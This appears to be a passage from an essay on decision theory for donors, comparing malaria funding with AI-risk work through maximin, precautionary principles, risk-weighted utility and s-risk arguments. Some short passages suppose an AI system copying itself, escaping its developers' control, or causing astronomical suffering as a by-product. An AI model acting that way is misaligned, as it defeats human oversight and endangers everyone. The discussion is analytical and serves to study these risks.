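### Donors' attitudes to risk and ambiguity

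Schoenegger and Costa-Gomes (2022), in *Sure-thing vs. probabilistic charitable giving*, studied a choice much closer to the one between A and B. They recruited a representative sample of 1,506 people in the United Kingdom and kept 1,245 for the analysis. Participants earned 75 pence for filling in surveys and could give some or all of it to one of two real charities. The "sure-thing" charity provided malaria nets, deworming or cash transfers, and the "probabilistic" charity worked on pandemics, nuclear war or the risk from AI.

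Only 35.8 percent of participants gave anything, and 84.7 percent of those donors chose a sure-thing charity. About 30 percent of all participants therefore gave to a sure-thing charity, and between 5 and 6 percent gave to a probabilistic one. Later, when each participant saw a single charity, 36.3 percent of those shown a sure-thing charity donated, compared with 22.8 percent of those shown a probabilistic one.

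The researchers expected people who dislike risk or ambiguity to prefer sure-thing charities. To measure attitudes to risk, they showed participants 25 boxes, one of which contained a "bomb". Participants earned 2 pence for each box they opened but lost everything if they opened the one with the bomb. The paper classed the 83.7 percent who opened fewer than 13 boxes as risk-averse, which slightly overstates the share because opening 12 boxes has the same expected payoff as opening 13. To measure attitudes to ambiguity, the researchers asked participants to price bets on two urns, one with five red and five black balls and one with an unknown mixture. About a third valued the bet on the unknown urn less.

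Neither attitude predicted which charity people chose. Further tests suggested that opening one more box changed the chance of choosing a probabilistic charity by less than 1 percentage point, though over ten boxes this could add up to a noticeable difference. A game played for pennies may also be a poor guide to how people feel about risks to other people's lives. It is unclear which charity a cautious donor should prefer, because fear of wasting the gift is a reason to fund malaria nets, while fear of a global catastrophe is a reason to fund work against it.

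Beliefs about impact were more closely related to the choice. Donors who gave to a probabilistic charity tended to rate it as more effective, with a correlation of 0.42, although they rated it after choosing. Many donors may therefore have picked malaria nets because they thought nets do more good, rather than because they wanted certainty. In a separate survey, 101 people rated how likely each charity's work was to succeed, on a scale from 0 to 10. The malaria charity averaged 7.4 and the AI charity 4.2. People who believed the AI charity had a one-in-a-million chance of success would be unlikely to have rated it that high.

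The charities also differ in whom they help and how familiar their work is. Schoenegger and Costa-Gomes tried to isolate the effect of probability by removing the charities' names and causes from the descriptions shown to some participants. They explained expected value to others. Too few people donated in either version to give a clear result.

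## Testing whether a real catastrophe meets the conditions for maximin

Rawls defended maximin only for choices in which nobody can estimate the probabilities, the chooser gives up little by taking the safe option, and the alternatives could have unacceptable outcomes. Some philosophers and lawyers think that a few real decisions nearly meet these conditions, including decisions about climate change and AI. If they are right about AI, a donor could use maximin for decisions about AI without having to use it for everyday choices such as crossing a street.

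### Gardiner's core precautionary principle

Under a precautionary principle, people should act against a serious threat before scientists are sure about it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* quotes a well-known version from the Rio Declaration of 1992, under which a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage. This version does not specify when people have to act.

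In 2006 the philosopher Stephen Gardiner proposed a more definite version, built on Rawls's conditions. Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, quotes Gardiner's opening example. One option gives a person either $100 or a bullet, and the other gives either $50 or a slap on the wrist. Someone who has no idea of the probabilities would be foolish to risk the bullet for an extra $50.

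Gardiner's "Rawlsian Core Precautionary Principle" calls for precautions when a choice meets Rawls's three conditions and the feared outcome is also realistic. He argued that climate change qualifies because the climate system is too complex for reliable probabilities about the size and timing of the damage, the damage could be catastrophic, and the world economy can manage the cost of cutting emissions. In his view, people who argue about climate precautions disagree about whether the conditions hold, such as which outcomes are unacceptable, rather than about the principle.

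Sunstein, an American legal scholar, disputes the claim about cost. He thinks countries following maximin on climate change would have to spend a great deal immediately, which would probably raise energy prices, unemployment and poverty. Gardiner also applied his principle to genetically modified crops, an example Sunstein considers badly dated. Strict regulation of those crops could deprive very poor people of cheap nutrition.

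### Sunstein's qualified defense of maximin

Under Knightian uncertainty, named after the economist Frank Knight, people can list the possible outcomes but cannot assign probabilities to them. Sunstein distinguishes this pure form from "bounded" uncertainty, in which people know only that a probability lies within some range.

Uncertainty within known bounds often doesn't affect a decision. A regulation that costs $100 million and has benefits between $150 million and $5 billion is worth adopting even if the benefits are at the low end. Sunstein calls this reasoning breakeven analysis. It does not settle the choice between the malaria program (A) and the AI-risk work (B), because A saves 2,000 expected lives and B saves between 0 and 8,000.

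Sunstein thinks maximin is a serious candidate under Knightian uncertainty, where people do not know the probabilities of the outcomes. Economists have objected that only an infinitely cautious person would follow it, someone who would turn down a 99.9999 percent chance of great wealth to avoid the remaining chance of something terrible. Sunstein answers that this objection assumes known probabilities. He accepts the objection when people know that the probability of the terrible outcome is tiny, say between 0.02 and 0.05 percent.

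Some economists, such as Milton Friedman, denied that Knightian uncertainty exists, arguing that people's choices always reveal some probabilities. Harsanyi argued against Rawls in the same way. Sunstein replies that his two Labradors also reveal probabilities through their choices about cars and strangers, without knowing the odds. That is a good reply to Friedman but a weaker one to Harsanyi, who could agree that the numbers are guesses and still ask why people should prefer maximin to a guess.

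In his own test, Sunstein considers how much worse the worst case is than the other bad outcomes, and what people give up by avoiding it. Suppose one option could turn out anywhere from −5 to 10 and another from −6 to 15. Maximin selects the first. This is sensible if the difference between −5 and −6 is a matter of life and death, but not if it is trivial and the difference between 10 and 15 is large. People can often make such comparisons without probabilities.

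Sunstein also thinks maximin could leave a society in real poverty. In his example, a society faces ten hazards that might be catastrophic, with unknown probabilities, and ten others that would be bad or extremely bad, some of them 90 percent likely. Removing any hazard is expensive. If the society follows maximin, it pays to remove the potential catastrophes first and may have nothing left for the harms that are very likely to happen. A government that tried to eliminate every conceivable threat from AI, pandemics and nuclear war before buying malaria medicine would be in much the same position.

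Sunstein doubts that anyone has grounds for choosing between 10 and 60 percent as the probability that AI will do horrific harm within 50 years. He considers strong protective measures reasonable when waiting for more information would be imprudent, but he warns that eliminating AI's worst cases would sacrifice extraordinary gains in health, safety and wealth.

### Whether AI catastrophe meets the conditions

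Forecasters publish probabilities of an AI catastrophe, but their estimates are so far apart that the condition that nobody can estimate the probability may still hold. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn 2026) cites a study in which a group of skeptics put the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI at 0.1 percent, while a group concerned about the risk put it at 25 percent.

Lohn adds that a single probability estimate doesn't show how much evidence supports it. Suppose a woman has seen three sides of a die, one with a star and two blank. She might say the probability of rolling a star is one third. But the three unseen sides could all be blank or all have stars, so the true figure could be anywhere from one sixth to two thirds. Similarly, two experts can both say 25 percent when one has thorough evidence and the other has almost none. The second might be ignorant about 99.6 percent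 of the question and find that the evidence on the remaining 0.4 percent is three to one against catastrophe.

Narayanan and Kapoor, in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, conclude that governments should not rely on forecasts of existential risk from AI at all. They write that if somebody announced an 80 percent probability that aliens would land within ten years, people would ask for evidence. A Metaculus employee replied in *a case for nuanced risk assessment* that published forecasts make it possible to track who predicts AI progress accurately. This works for questions that are answered within a year or two. But a good record on those questions is only indirect evidence that a forecaster is right about extinction, and nobody could score a forecast of extinction if it came true.

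*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) argues that the main obstacle to estimating AI risk is that analysts cannot list the large-scale harms AI might cause, so they do not know what to assign probabilities to. It proposes generating catastrophic scenarios systematically before estimating anything. Better forecasting would not solve this problem, and neither would maximin, which also needs a list of outcomes.

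The probability estimates are therefore poor, but good enough for some decisions. A precaution that removed the whole risk would save an expected 8 million lives at the skeptics' 0.1 percent and 2 billion at 25 percent, counting only people now alive. It would pass a breakeven test at either probability as long as it led to fewer than 8 million deaths.

Precautions differ in how much they sacrifice. A two-week safety test before a company releases a new system is a small sacrifice compared with the danger, but a long halt to AI development may not be. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares developing AI far beyond human ability to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. Considering only people who already exist, he finds that even a high probability of catastrophe is often worth accepting, and that giving extra weight to the worse-off makes the best time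 to develop it earlier still. He leaves out the goal of minimizing existential risk for its own sake, which could change the answer. Haggstrom, in *full speed ahead*, calls the position abhorrent, and notes that his own chances of living to 65 are at stake.

A delay can do more good than harm in expectation and still fail Rawls's test. Suppose advanced AI would end malaria and nothing else would. At 600,000 deaths a year, 6 million people would die during a ten-year delay. If the delay also removed a 0.1 percent risk of extinction, it would save 8 million lives in expectation, so it would have higher expected utility. But nobody could say that people care little about losing 6 million lives. The argument for delay here depends on the probability of extinction, which maximin ignores.

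Extinction is clearly unacceptable. However, Rawls's reasoning also requires the cautious option to guarantee an acceptable minimum, and B does not, because extinction remains possible whichever option the donor funds. A treaty that reliably stopped dangerous AI development would come closer to guaranteeing that minimum, but Metaculus forecasters attribute about 2 of the 5 percentage points of extinction risk to causes other than AI. Anyone who applies maximin to AI has to set those other threats aside, much as Gardiner did when he applied it to climate change.

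### Whether severe poverty meets the conditions

Severe poverty fails the test mainly because people know so much about it. A donor to a malaria program doesn't need a rule designed for unknown probabilities. This is no reason to spend less on reducing poverty, since expected utility already gives full weight to a harm that is certain.

In other respects poverty fits Rawls's description better than AI does. Children are already dying of preventable diseases, which is intolerable, and a rich donor gives up little to prevent such a death. Ranking causes by whether they meet all of Rawls's conditions would be perverse, because a threat would lose priority whenever researchers learned how likely it was.

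Poverty also makes it harder for AI precautions to meet the conditions for maximin. Rawls's condition about gains above the minimum applies to a chooser who might turn out to be anyone, but a donor or government knows its own position, and the burdens of its choices fall on other people. Turner and Hartzell (2004), in *The Lack of Clarity in the Precautionary Principle*, find the same gap in the Wingspread statement of 1998, another well-known precautionary principle. It says that precautionary measures "should be taken" but doesn't specify who should take them or pay for them.

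Whether a real catastrophe meets the conditions for maximin depends on what counts as a satisfactory minimum. *A Satisfactory Minimum Conception of Justice* (Kaufman 2013) discusses the criticism that Rawls's account of this minimum was too imprecise. For a comfortable person, the minimum that a precaution protects might be life as it is now. Someone in extreme poverty already lives below any reasonable minimum, and the gains she could still make include food and medicine. The cost of precaution would not be small for her if the money would otherwise have paid for her child's malaria medicine, though it could be if the money came from spending on luxuries. She also has a stake in preventing extinction, since it would kill her too, but this does not make the loss of the medicine small.

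The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Aldred's alternative reading of the condition, on which some outcomes are so bad that no gain could outweigh them. This would allow a chooser to refuse any benefit that came with a risk of extinction. But a parent could also say that no gain could outweigh the death of a child. If both outcomes are beyond compensation, the donor can't use Aldred's reading to choose between A and B.

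### Precautions that could themselves cause a catastrophe

The philosopher Neil Manson objected in 2002 to what he called the catastrophe principle, under which the mere possibility of a catastrophe is enough to require a precaution. Any precaution could itself cause a catastrophe, so the principle would also require people not to take it. Turner and Hartzell compare this with an objection to Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because unbelief might bring eternal punishment. The objection is that God might instead punish people who believe for that reason.

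With AI, the danger from precaution is more than a logical possibility. If only the careful companies paused, a careless one might take the lead. A world that gave up advanced AI might also lack a defense against an engineered pandemic. Bostrom warns that badly implemented pauses could do more harm than good.

Defenders of precaution usually reply that a threat must be plausible to count. This requirement rules out the vengeful God and most of the catastrophes someone could invent to block a safety test. It does not help when there is real evidence of danger on both sides. If extinction is a realistic outcome with or without a pause, maximin may rank the two options equally, and governments have to ask which is more likely to lead to extinction.

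### How plausible a threat has to be

Hopster (2021), in *Climate Uncertainty, Real Possibilities and the Precautionary Principle*, finds a tension in Gardiner's conditions. If people have no probabilities, it is hard to see how they could know that an outcome is realistic, because any evidence that it is realistic also supports some probability, however rough. Hopster therefore takes the condition about probabilities to mean that they are unclear rather than absent. Forecasts of AI catastrophe fit this description well.

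In Hopster's version of the principle, a threat must first meet a minimum standard of plausibility. Once it does, the worse the harm would be, the less evidence people need before acting. He thinks the fear that 5G phone networks damage health does not meet the minimum, so the number of people who use phones is irrelevant. In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, Price (2023) proposes a sliding scale on which a more disastrous failure must be more improbable before people can safely ignore it.

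AI catastrophe passes either test if the median estimate of 5 percent in surveys of AI researchers is even roughly right. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) classes it among threats whose existence scientists dispute, and argues that such threats could in theory require precautionary regulation. In *High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research*, Chappell argues that philosophers who dismiss AI risk must either be confident that it is negligible or think that people should ignore a risk that is not, and he finds both positions unreasonable.

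Setting the minimum is difficult. Turner and Hartzell point out that if it is too high, the principle excludes the cases of scientific uncertainty it was meant to cover. If it is too low, Manson's objection applies again. Hopster grants that the boundary is vague but says there are clear cases on both sides. Option B is not a clear case. Hopster also requires some grounds for thinking that the remedy would work, and a donor can find AI catastrophe plausible while doubting that this $10 million would help prevent it.

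Hopster says that weak evidence should make people less cautious, provided the outcome in question stays the same. Suppose an analysis puts the risk of extinction at 5 percent but has only a 40 percent chance of being sound. He would multiply the two figures, which gives 2 percent. This assumes that there is no risk if the analysis is unsound. If the risk in that case is 10 percent, the total is 8 percent. Doubts about AI forecasts can therefore raise the estimate as well as lower it.

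Whether a risk passes the minimum also depends on how many decisions people assess together. Drawing on Johanna Thoma, Kate Vredenburgh argues in *AI Survival Stories, Types of Risk, and the Precautionary Principle* (2025) that each new AI system may add too little risk to require caution, although the whole series adds a lot. For example, if each of 1,000 releases carries an independent 1 in 10,000 risk of extinction, the total risk is about 9.5 percent. The principle does not specify whether to judge one release or all of them, and Vredenburgh expects politicians to choose the narrower view. The same problem affects donations. One gift to B lowers the risk by at most 1 in a million, but 1,000 such gifts could lower it by up to 1 in 1,000 if their effects added up.

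### Whether the conditions leave maximin any work to do

Critics also call the principle trivial. Sunstein writes that people who can remove a possible catastrophe for $1 might as well pay, a conclusion that does not require maximin.

A short calculation supports this charge. Let *L* be the loss from a catastrophe, *c* the cost of a precaution that would prevent it, and *p* its probability. Expected utility favors the precaution if *pL* is greater than *c*. Now suppose that a threat counts as realistic only if its probability is at least *q*. Then expected utility favors the precaution against every realistic threat for which

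*c* < *qL*.

If the probability *q* of catastrophe is 0.1 percent and the loss *L* is 8 billion lives, the expected loss *qL* is 8 million lives. Maximin and expected utility agree if the precaution sacrifices less than that. They can disagree if it sacrifices more, but the sacrifice is then so large that Rawls's conditions no longer hold. Maximin could change the decision only if *q* were so small that *qL* was a minor loss, and a threat that improbable might not count as realistic.

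Gardiner's principle may still help a committee whose members cannot agree on a probability, because it gives them other questions to discuss, such as who would bear the cost. *There is no core to precaution* (2009) doubts even this, arguing that various practices from navigation match people's intuitions about precaution better than Gardiner's single principle. Sunstein thinks people have to use their judgment when precaution is expensive and the worst case is terrible, and he does not claim that maximin settles such hard cases.

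The clearest case for maximin would be a narrow decision. Suppose an AI company plans to let a new system copy itself to other computers. Its engineers have specific evidence that the system could escape their control and cause a catastrophe, but no basis for saying how likely that is. The company should leave the feature out, because it would save customers only a little time and omitting it would remove the danger without creating another.

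Changing one fact can remove the case for using maximin. If tests showed how often the system escaped, the company could weigh the expected harm against the benefit. If hospitals needed the feature to contain an epidemic, many people could die if the company left it out. If a competitor were about to release the same feature, leaving it out would not guarantee anyone's safety. The donor's choice has the last two problems, because funding B means not saving the 2,000 people A would save, and extinction would still be possible.

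## Deciding whether the worst outcome is extinction or astronomical suffering

Anyone who uses maximin to guard against an AI catastrophe has to decide which catastrophe is worst, and it may not be extinction. Suppose the 80 billion future people in the running example could each have 50 years of happiness or 50 years of misery, and a year of misery is as bad as a year of happiness is good. The happy future is worth 4 trillion years of happiness, and the miserable one minus 4 trillion. If humanity dies out, these people never exist, and their total is zero. Extinction is therefore much worse than the happy future but better than the miserable one.

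Any view that adds up welfare and gives an empty world a value of zero produces this order, as long as some lives are worse than no life at all. The deaths of people now alive count against extinction, but a large enough amount of future misery outweighs them. On such a view, maximin is a rule for avoiding vast suffering. When extinction was the worst outcome, Option C seemed worth almost any sacrifice because it made extinction impossible. Here it no longer seems worth that much, because a miserable future would still be possible. If someone could guarantee humanity a painless end, maximin would rank that above C.

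### Risks of astronomical suffering

Researchers call risks of astronomical suffering s-risks, short for suffering risks. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2016) defines them as risks of events that cause suffering "in cosmically significant amounts", compared with the suffering one should expect in the future anyway. Daniel (2017), in the introductory talk *S-risks*, requires severe suffering that vastly exceeds all the suffering on Earth so far. He compares risks by their scope (how many individuals they affect) and their severity (how bad they are for each one), and s-risks are extreme in both. A fatal car crash is severe but affects few people, and lifelong torture is more severe still.

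A permanently miserable world would also be an existential catastrophe, because it would destroy humanity's potential. But some s-risks are not existential risks. The Center on Long-Term Risk gives the example of a future with 10²⁵ unhappy beings and 10³⁵ happy ones. Someone who adds up welfare might consider that future excellent, so only s-risks in which suffering predominates are candidates, alongside extinction, for the worst outcome.

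Most of the AI scenarios assume that software could be sentient. Daniel worries that people might create huge numbers of artificial minds that cannot use language, without noticing that those minds are suffering. A powerful AI that was indifferent to suffering might also cause it as a by-product. In a standard thought experiment, an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips might run simulations that contain sentient beings, or use worker programs that learn through pain, as people learn not to touch a hot plate. The center adds that such an AI would have a reason to spread through space, where it could do all this on a far larger scale. Conflict could also lead to suffering, because one side might try to extort concessions from a more compassionate opponent by threatening to create it. DiGiovanni's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* distinguishes incidental and intentional harms like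 these from natural s-risks, which arise without anyone's involvement.

None of the accidental routes requires sadism. Daniel points out that factory farming and most wars cause immense suffering that few people want for its own sake. Sotala and Gloor (2017), in *Superintelligence as a cause or cure for risks of astronomical suffering*, consider s-risks comparable to extinction in both severity and probability. The center argues that even if each route to vast suffering is improbable, it may be fairly likely that at least one occurs. But there are also many routes to unplanned happiness, as the center acknowledges, and this weakens the argument. The center expects the future to contain more happiness than suffering, though it rejects the ratio of a million to one that some people have suggested.

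Daniel considers the argument that people should prevent the worst risks, that s-risks are the worst, and that people should therefore prevent s-risks. He rejects it because it ignores how probable a risk is, how easily people can reduce it and how many others are already working on it.

### The case for ranking extinction last

Many people feel that nothing could be worse than human extinction. *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival* (Mogensen, 2023) describes two reasons why extinction might matter beyond the deaths it would cause. It would prevent an enormous number of flourishing lives, and it would destroy humanity, which some philosophers think people should conserve as something valuable in itself.

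A miserable future is worse than extinction, even counting the flourishing lives that extinction would prevent. In the opening example, both outcomes lose 4 trillion years of happiness, but the miserable future also adds 4 trillion years of misery. Because outcome maximin ignores probability, the miserable future still counts as the worst outcome even if it is too improbable to plan for.

Extinction could be the worst outcome if the value of humanity itself outweighed any amount of misery. Pettigrew (2022), in *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, doubts this. He thinks people value humanity for what it can do, such as making art or caring for one another, which it would never do in a future of unbroken misery. He gives a similar answer to the suggestion that people want humanity to continue, or owe this to ancestors who made sacrifices for it. He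 thinks they and their ancestors want humanity to continue in a good way, not just to continue.

A more practical argument for survival is that a cruel regime might fall, whereas extinction is permanent. This is a good reason to prefer survival when nobody knows how long the misery would last, but it does not apply to a future that is miserable to the end.

At the other extreme, Knutsson's *Ethical analysis of purported risks and disasters* (2025) denies that a lack of future happiness is a disaster. He compares this lack to a lifeless planet, which nobody needs to rescue. Negative utilitarianism, which holds that an outcome is worse whenever it contains more suffering, has a similar implication. R. N. Smart objected in 1958 that it would justify using a weapon that killed everyone painlessly. Mogensen notes that this follows only if the weapon also kills all other sentient animals, since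 human extinction alone might not minimize suffering.

Many philosophers take a related view, the procreation asymmetry, more seriously. It holds that adding a miserable life makes the world worse, but adding a happy life does not make it better. The asymmetry seems to favor extinction over any future that contains even a few miserable people. Mogensen uses an example with three possible worlds to argue that it does not.

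| | First person | Second person | Third person |
|---|---|---|---|
| World 1 | 5 | Never exists | Never exists |
| World 2 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| World 3 | 5 | −1 | 5 |

World 2 adds two lives worth living to World 1, so under the asymmetry it is neither better nor worse than World 1. World 3 is better than World 2, because the third person gains 4 and the second loses only 2. If World 1 were better than World 3, it would also be better than World 2, which contradicts the asymmetry. So World 1 is not better than World 3, even though World 3 contains a life not worth living. Mogensen adds that happy lives can cancel out other good things in the same way, so people who accept the asymmetry may also find it hard to show that survival is better than extinction.

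### Pettigrew's model

Pettigrew's paper is about longtermism, the view that the most urgent priorities are to ensure that humanity has a long future and to make that future good. He imagines a donor who can do nothing, give to a Happy Future Fund that works to prevent extinction, or give to a Quiet End Foundation that works to end humanity painlessly. One unit of value is a year of human life at an extraordinary level of pleasure, so the long happy future, with 10 billion people at a time for a billion years, has a value of 10¹⁹ units.

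| Future | Value | Probability if the donor does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Long and happy | 10¹⁹ | 1 in 100,000 |
| Long and mediocre, or happy but shorter | 10¹¹ | About 99 percent |
| Extinction within a century | 10⁴ | 1 in 100 |
| Long and miserable | −10¹⁹ | 1 in 10 million |

Each donation changes the probability of extinction by 1 in 100,000. (Pettigrew's text has 1 in 10,000, but his formulas and result use the smaller figure.) The probabilities of the other futures change in proportion, so a gift to the Happy Future Fund makes both the long happy future and the long miserable one more likely. The next table shows the net effect of these changes under expected utility and under risk-weighted expected utility. The latter is Buchak's rule, which gives worse outcomes extra weight, here with the risk function *r*(*p*) = *p*^1.5.

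| Future | Change in probability | Change in expected utility | Change in risk-weighted expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long and happy | +1 in 10 billion | +1,010 million | +4.8 million |
| Mediocre or shorter | +1 in 100,000 | +1 million | +1.5 million |
| Extinction | −1 in 100,000 | Almost none | Almost none |
| Long and miserable | +1 in a trillion | −10 million | −15.2 million |
| Total | | +1,001 million | −8.9 million |

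In expected utility, the gift is worth about a billion years of extremely happy life. Pettigrew compares this with saving 100 young children from a fatal illness, which would add around 7,000 years. The gift makes both the happy and the miserable future slightly more likely, but its expected utility is high because the happy future is 100 times as likely as the miserable one.

The risk-averse rule reverses this because the happy future is both the best outcome and very improbable. Its weight falls from 1 in 100,000 to about 1 in 32 million, while the weight of the miserable future rises from 1 in 10 million to about 1 in 6.7 million. The Quiet End Foundation then ranks first, doing nothing second and the Happy Future Fund last. The rule is not extremely cautious. A birdwatcher with the same risk function would prefer a guarantee of seeing 4 new species to a 10 percent chance of seeing 100,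 but would prefer that chance to a guarantee of seeing only 3. Mogensen calculates that certain extinction ranks above survival once the exponent exceeds about 1.38.

Strict outcome maximin ranks all three options equally, because the miserable future remains possible whatever the donor does.

Pettigrew finds that his result holds for any probability of extinction if the exponent is at least 1.5. With an exponent of exactly 1.5, it also holds if goods such as art and science make the happy future up to 2.5 times as valuable. The result is much more sensitive to the probability of the miserable future. If that probability were 1 in 25 million instead of 1 in 10 million, the Happy Future Fund would rank first again with the same exponent. Nobody can estimate such a probability precisely enough to tell the two figures apart.

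So far, the argument applies only to cautious donors. Pettigrew extends it to everyone with the example of eight hikers roped together on a mountain. Five would risk serious injury to reach the summit and three would rather go down, but the leader has no time to consult them. Pettigrew thinks the leader should take them down, because a choice that could harm other people should give extra weight to the more cautious among them. Since most people dislike risk, and future people probably will too, even a bold donor should choose cautiously on their behalf.

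Pettigrew intends this as a challenge to longtermists, not as advice to donors. He expects many readers to conclude that longtermists are wrong about what makes a future good, or about judging acts by their outcomes. He writes of his own overall conclusion, "I confess, I don't know", and hopes the paper will not change where people give.

### Whose attitudes to risk should count

In *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction*, Kowalczyk and Venkatesh (2024) see little reason for donors to adopt other people's attitudes to risk, unless they are acting as elected representatives or legal proxies. They think the hiking example shows only that people should not expose others to serious harm without their consent. This explains why a surgeon may perform a risky but beneficial operation on a consenting patient, even without knowing how cautious the patient is. But the explanation does not entirely help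 longtermists, because people born into a miserable future would not have consented to it either.

Their other objection is that a choice can determine who will exist and how cautious those people will be. A woman could have a child in her turbulent twenties, who would have an even chance of a very happy or a very unhappy life and would grow up cautious. Or she could wait until her stable thirties and have a different child, who would certainly be satisfied with life but would grow up to love risk. Whichever child she has is the only person affected. The cautious child would favor waiting, while the risk-loving child would favor the gamble, so deferring to the person affected implies that she should have made the other choice. Decisions about human survival raise the same problem for billions of possible people.

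Mogensen (2022), in *Respect for others' risk attitudes and the long-run future*, objects that Pettigrew's method does not respect people's risk attitudes even when everyone is certain to exist. In his example, two people can either have a welfare of 5 each or take a coin toss that gives one of them 11 and the other 0. Both have the risk function *p*², so each values the toss at 2.75 and would refuse it. But total welfare is certain to be 11 with the toss and 10 without it, so a rule that applies their shared risk function to total welfare recommends the toss.

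Pettigrew discussed a similar conflict and replied that any plausible theory that aims at total welfare would produce it. That is a fair defense of maximizing total welfare, but it undermines the appeal to respect. Mogensen thinks a respectful rule would start from how each person values the gamble. Such a rule does not work for the long-term future, because someone who might never exist has no level of welfare in futures where she does not exist.

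### Whether extinction is the cautious choice

These objections do not affect a donor who is cautious on her own account. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh reply separately that she can work directly against permanent tyranny, war or factory farming. Pettigrew's own figures support this reply. A gift to the Quiet End Foundation lowers the probability of the miserable future by 1 in a trillion. On his risk-averse rule, the gift is worth only about 8.9 million units, because it also makes the better futures less likely. A gift that lowered that probability by the same amount without making extinction more likely would be worth about 15 million.

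Attempts to hasten extinction could also make a miserable future more likely. People are unlikely to stop having children voluntarily, so anyone who wanted to end humanity would probably have to use weapons, climate change or dangerous AI. If the attempt failed to kill everyone, the survivors could end up living in a ruined climate or under an AI's control.

Mogensen adds that the consequences of extinction are also uncertain, since an AI with alien values that destroyed humanity might go on to create suffering. Pettigrew's model excludes this possibility by assigning early extinction a small but certain positive value.

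Mogensen also shows that a donor who follows Buchak's rule may choose differently once she considers the rest of the universe. Suppose she can add 2 units of welfare for certain, or take an even chance of adding 1 or 4. With the function *p*², the certain option is worth 2 and the gamble 1.75. Suppose she is also unsure whether there are 0, 5 or 10 units elsewhere, with probabilities of 20, 60 and 20 percent. Including those units, the gamble is worth 5.57 and the certain option 5.4, because neither option is now free of risk. Mogensen adds a similar but far larger uncertainty to Pettigrew's model, and survival ranks above extinction even with an exponent of 21. This would answer Pettigrew, but it is strange that a decision about humanity should depend on the welfare of distant aliens.

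Kowalczyk and Venkatesh describe another odd result. Suppose there is a 30 percent chance that all civilizations become dystopias and a 70 percent chance that they all become utopias. A cautious donor would prefer extinction to this gamble. If humanity waited before ending itself, it would have an even chance of learning how to prevent civilization on a second planet as well. Waiting would therefore cut the chance of a dystopia there from 30 to 15 percent. But with the function *p*², going extinct now scores −2 and waiting scores −15.5, because waiting also makes a utopia less likely and the rule gives that loss more weight than the reduced danger. People who mainly want to prevent terrible suffering should therefore hesitate to use this rule.

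### Option B and the quality of the future

When extinction was the worst outcome, giving bad outcomes extra weight nearly doubled the value of option B, the AI-risk work. If a miserable future is worse than extinction, the extra weight can instead lower B's value. At the midpoint of its range, B reduces the probability of extinction by 1 in 2 million, one-twentieth of the change in Pettigrew's model. With his other figures, B would add about 50 million units of expected utility, but its value under his risk-averse rule would be about −440,000. Option A, the malaria program, adds up to 120,000, so it would be the better choice under that rule.

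A donor who cares only about the worst outcome should fund work to reduce extinction risk only if it makes terrible futures less likely overall. The Center on Long-Term Risk compares reducing extinction risk to "buying lottery tickets" on the distribution of possible futures. Whether reducing the risk is worthwhile depends on how much happiness it would take to make up for a given amount of suffering. In Pettigrew's model, a donor who maximizes expected utility would have to count misery about 100 times as heavily as happiness before prolonging the future lowered expected utility.

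What B funds therefore matters. Daniel thinks that disaster shelters and protection against deadly pandemics may reduce the risk of extinction without improving the future that follows. By contrast, ensuring that a superintelligent AI shut down after 1,000 years would do little to prevent extinction but would prevent longer-lasting suffering. Sotala and Gloor expect some AI safety work to reduce both dangers, and think other safeguards could target s-risks specifically. The Center on Long-Term Risk says on its *Research* page that it currently aims to address worst-case risks from advanced AI, and that its 2020 agenda on cooperation and conflict still influences its priorities.

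On Pettigrew's figures, prolonging the future through B would raise the probability of the miserable future by about 5 in 100 trillion. B would cancel this increase if it also lowered that probability by the same amount in some other way. But no researcher could measure so small an effect, or perhaps even tell whether the work helped or harmed.

Strict outcome maximin handles this choice badly too. The miserable future is possible under both options, so the choice depends only on how bad that future would be under each. If the misery began in ten years, the children saved by A would have ten good years followed by perhaps 50 terrible ones. A's worst outcome would then be slightly worse than B's, so maximin would favor B because B saves fewer children.

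### Extreme suffering among people alive today

Some people are already suffering about as badly as a person can. Ranking outcomes gives them no special priority, because much of their suffering will occur in every possible future, and the total is tiny compared with the billion years of misery in Pettigrew's miserable future. If 100 million people suffered this badly for ten years, that would be a billion person-years of suffering, one ten-billionth of the amount in Pettigrew's future. But his future has a probability of only 1 in 10 million. Weighting its suffering by that probability, which maximin does not do, makes it 1,000 times as great as today's rather than 10 billion times.

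Present suffering matters much more if we rank people instead of outcomes. A victim of an s-risk need not be worse off than someone who is being tortured now, since the s-risk may be worse because it has more victims. A donor who wants to help the worst-off individuals can therefore begin with people who already exist. However, Knutsson warns that future beings might be able to suffer more intensely than anyone today.

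Knutsson calls serious illness, bereavement and famine "personal disasters", and compares other uses of money with preventing them. He notes that relieving the pain of someone who will live anyway, such as an older person with chronic joint pain, creates little risk for others. Saving a life has more side effects, because the survivor may harm others or have descendants who face dangers. By this reasoning, pain relief would be a safer choice than A. But it is hard to accept that the harm a child might do is a serious reason not to save her from malaria.

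His objection to B is stronger. The people who would suffer in a miserable future are probably not those who would enjoy a happy one, so a donor who prolongs the future exposes some people to terrible harm to benefit others. Knutsson thinks a driver may slightly endanger pedestrians to get a badly injured person to a hospital, but not to give someone more pleasure. Creating happy future lives resembles the second case, though preventing extinction would also save billions of people from being killed. He recommends measures that prevent suffering both now and later, such as helping victims of war in ways that make further conflict less likely.

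## Comparing a measured benefit with an unknown probability: ambiguity aversion and minimax regret

Many studies have measured the effects of malaria medicine, but nobody has measured how much $10 million of AI-risk work lowers the probability of extinction. Some donors would avoid option B for that reason alone, even if they accepted that its average effect was larger than A's. This attitude, called ambiguity aversion, differs from the risk aversion in Buchak's rule, and the two can lead to opposite choices.

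### Steady programs, insurance and lottery tickets

Buchak compares three kinds of charity. A steady program, such as mosquito net distribution, does a small amount of good almost whatever happens. "Existential insurance", such as a campaign to abolish nuclear weapons, makes a terrible event less likely. An "existential lottery ticket", such as SpaceX's plan to colonize Mars, makes a wonderful event more likely.

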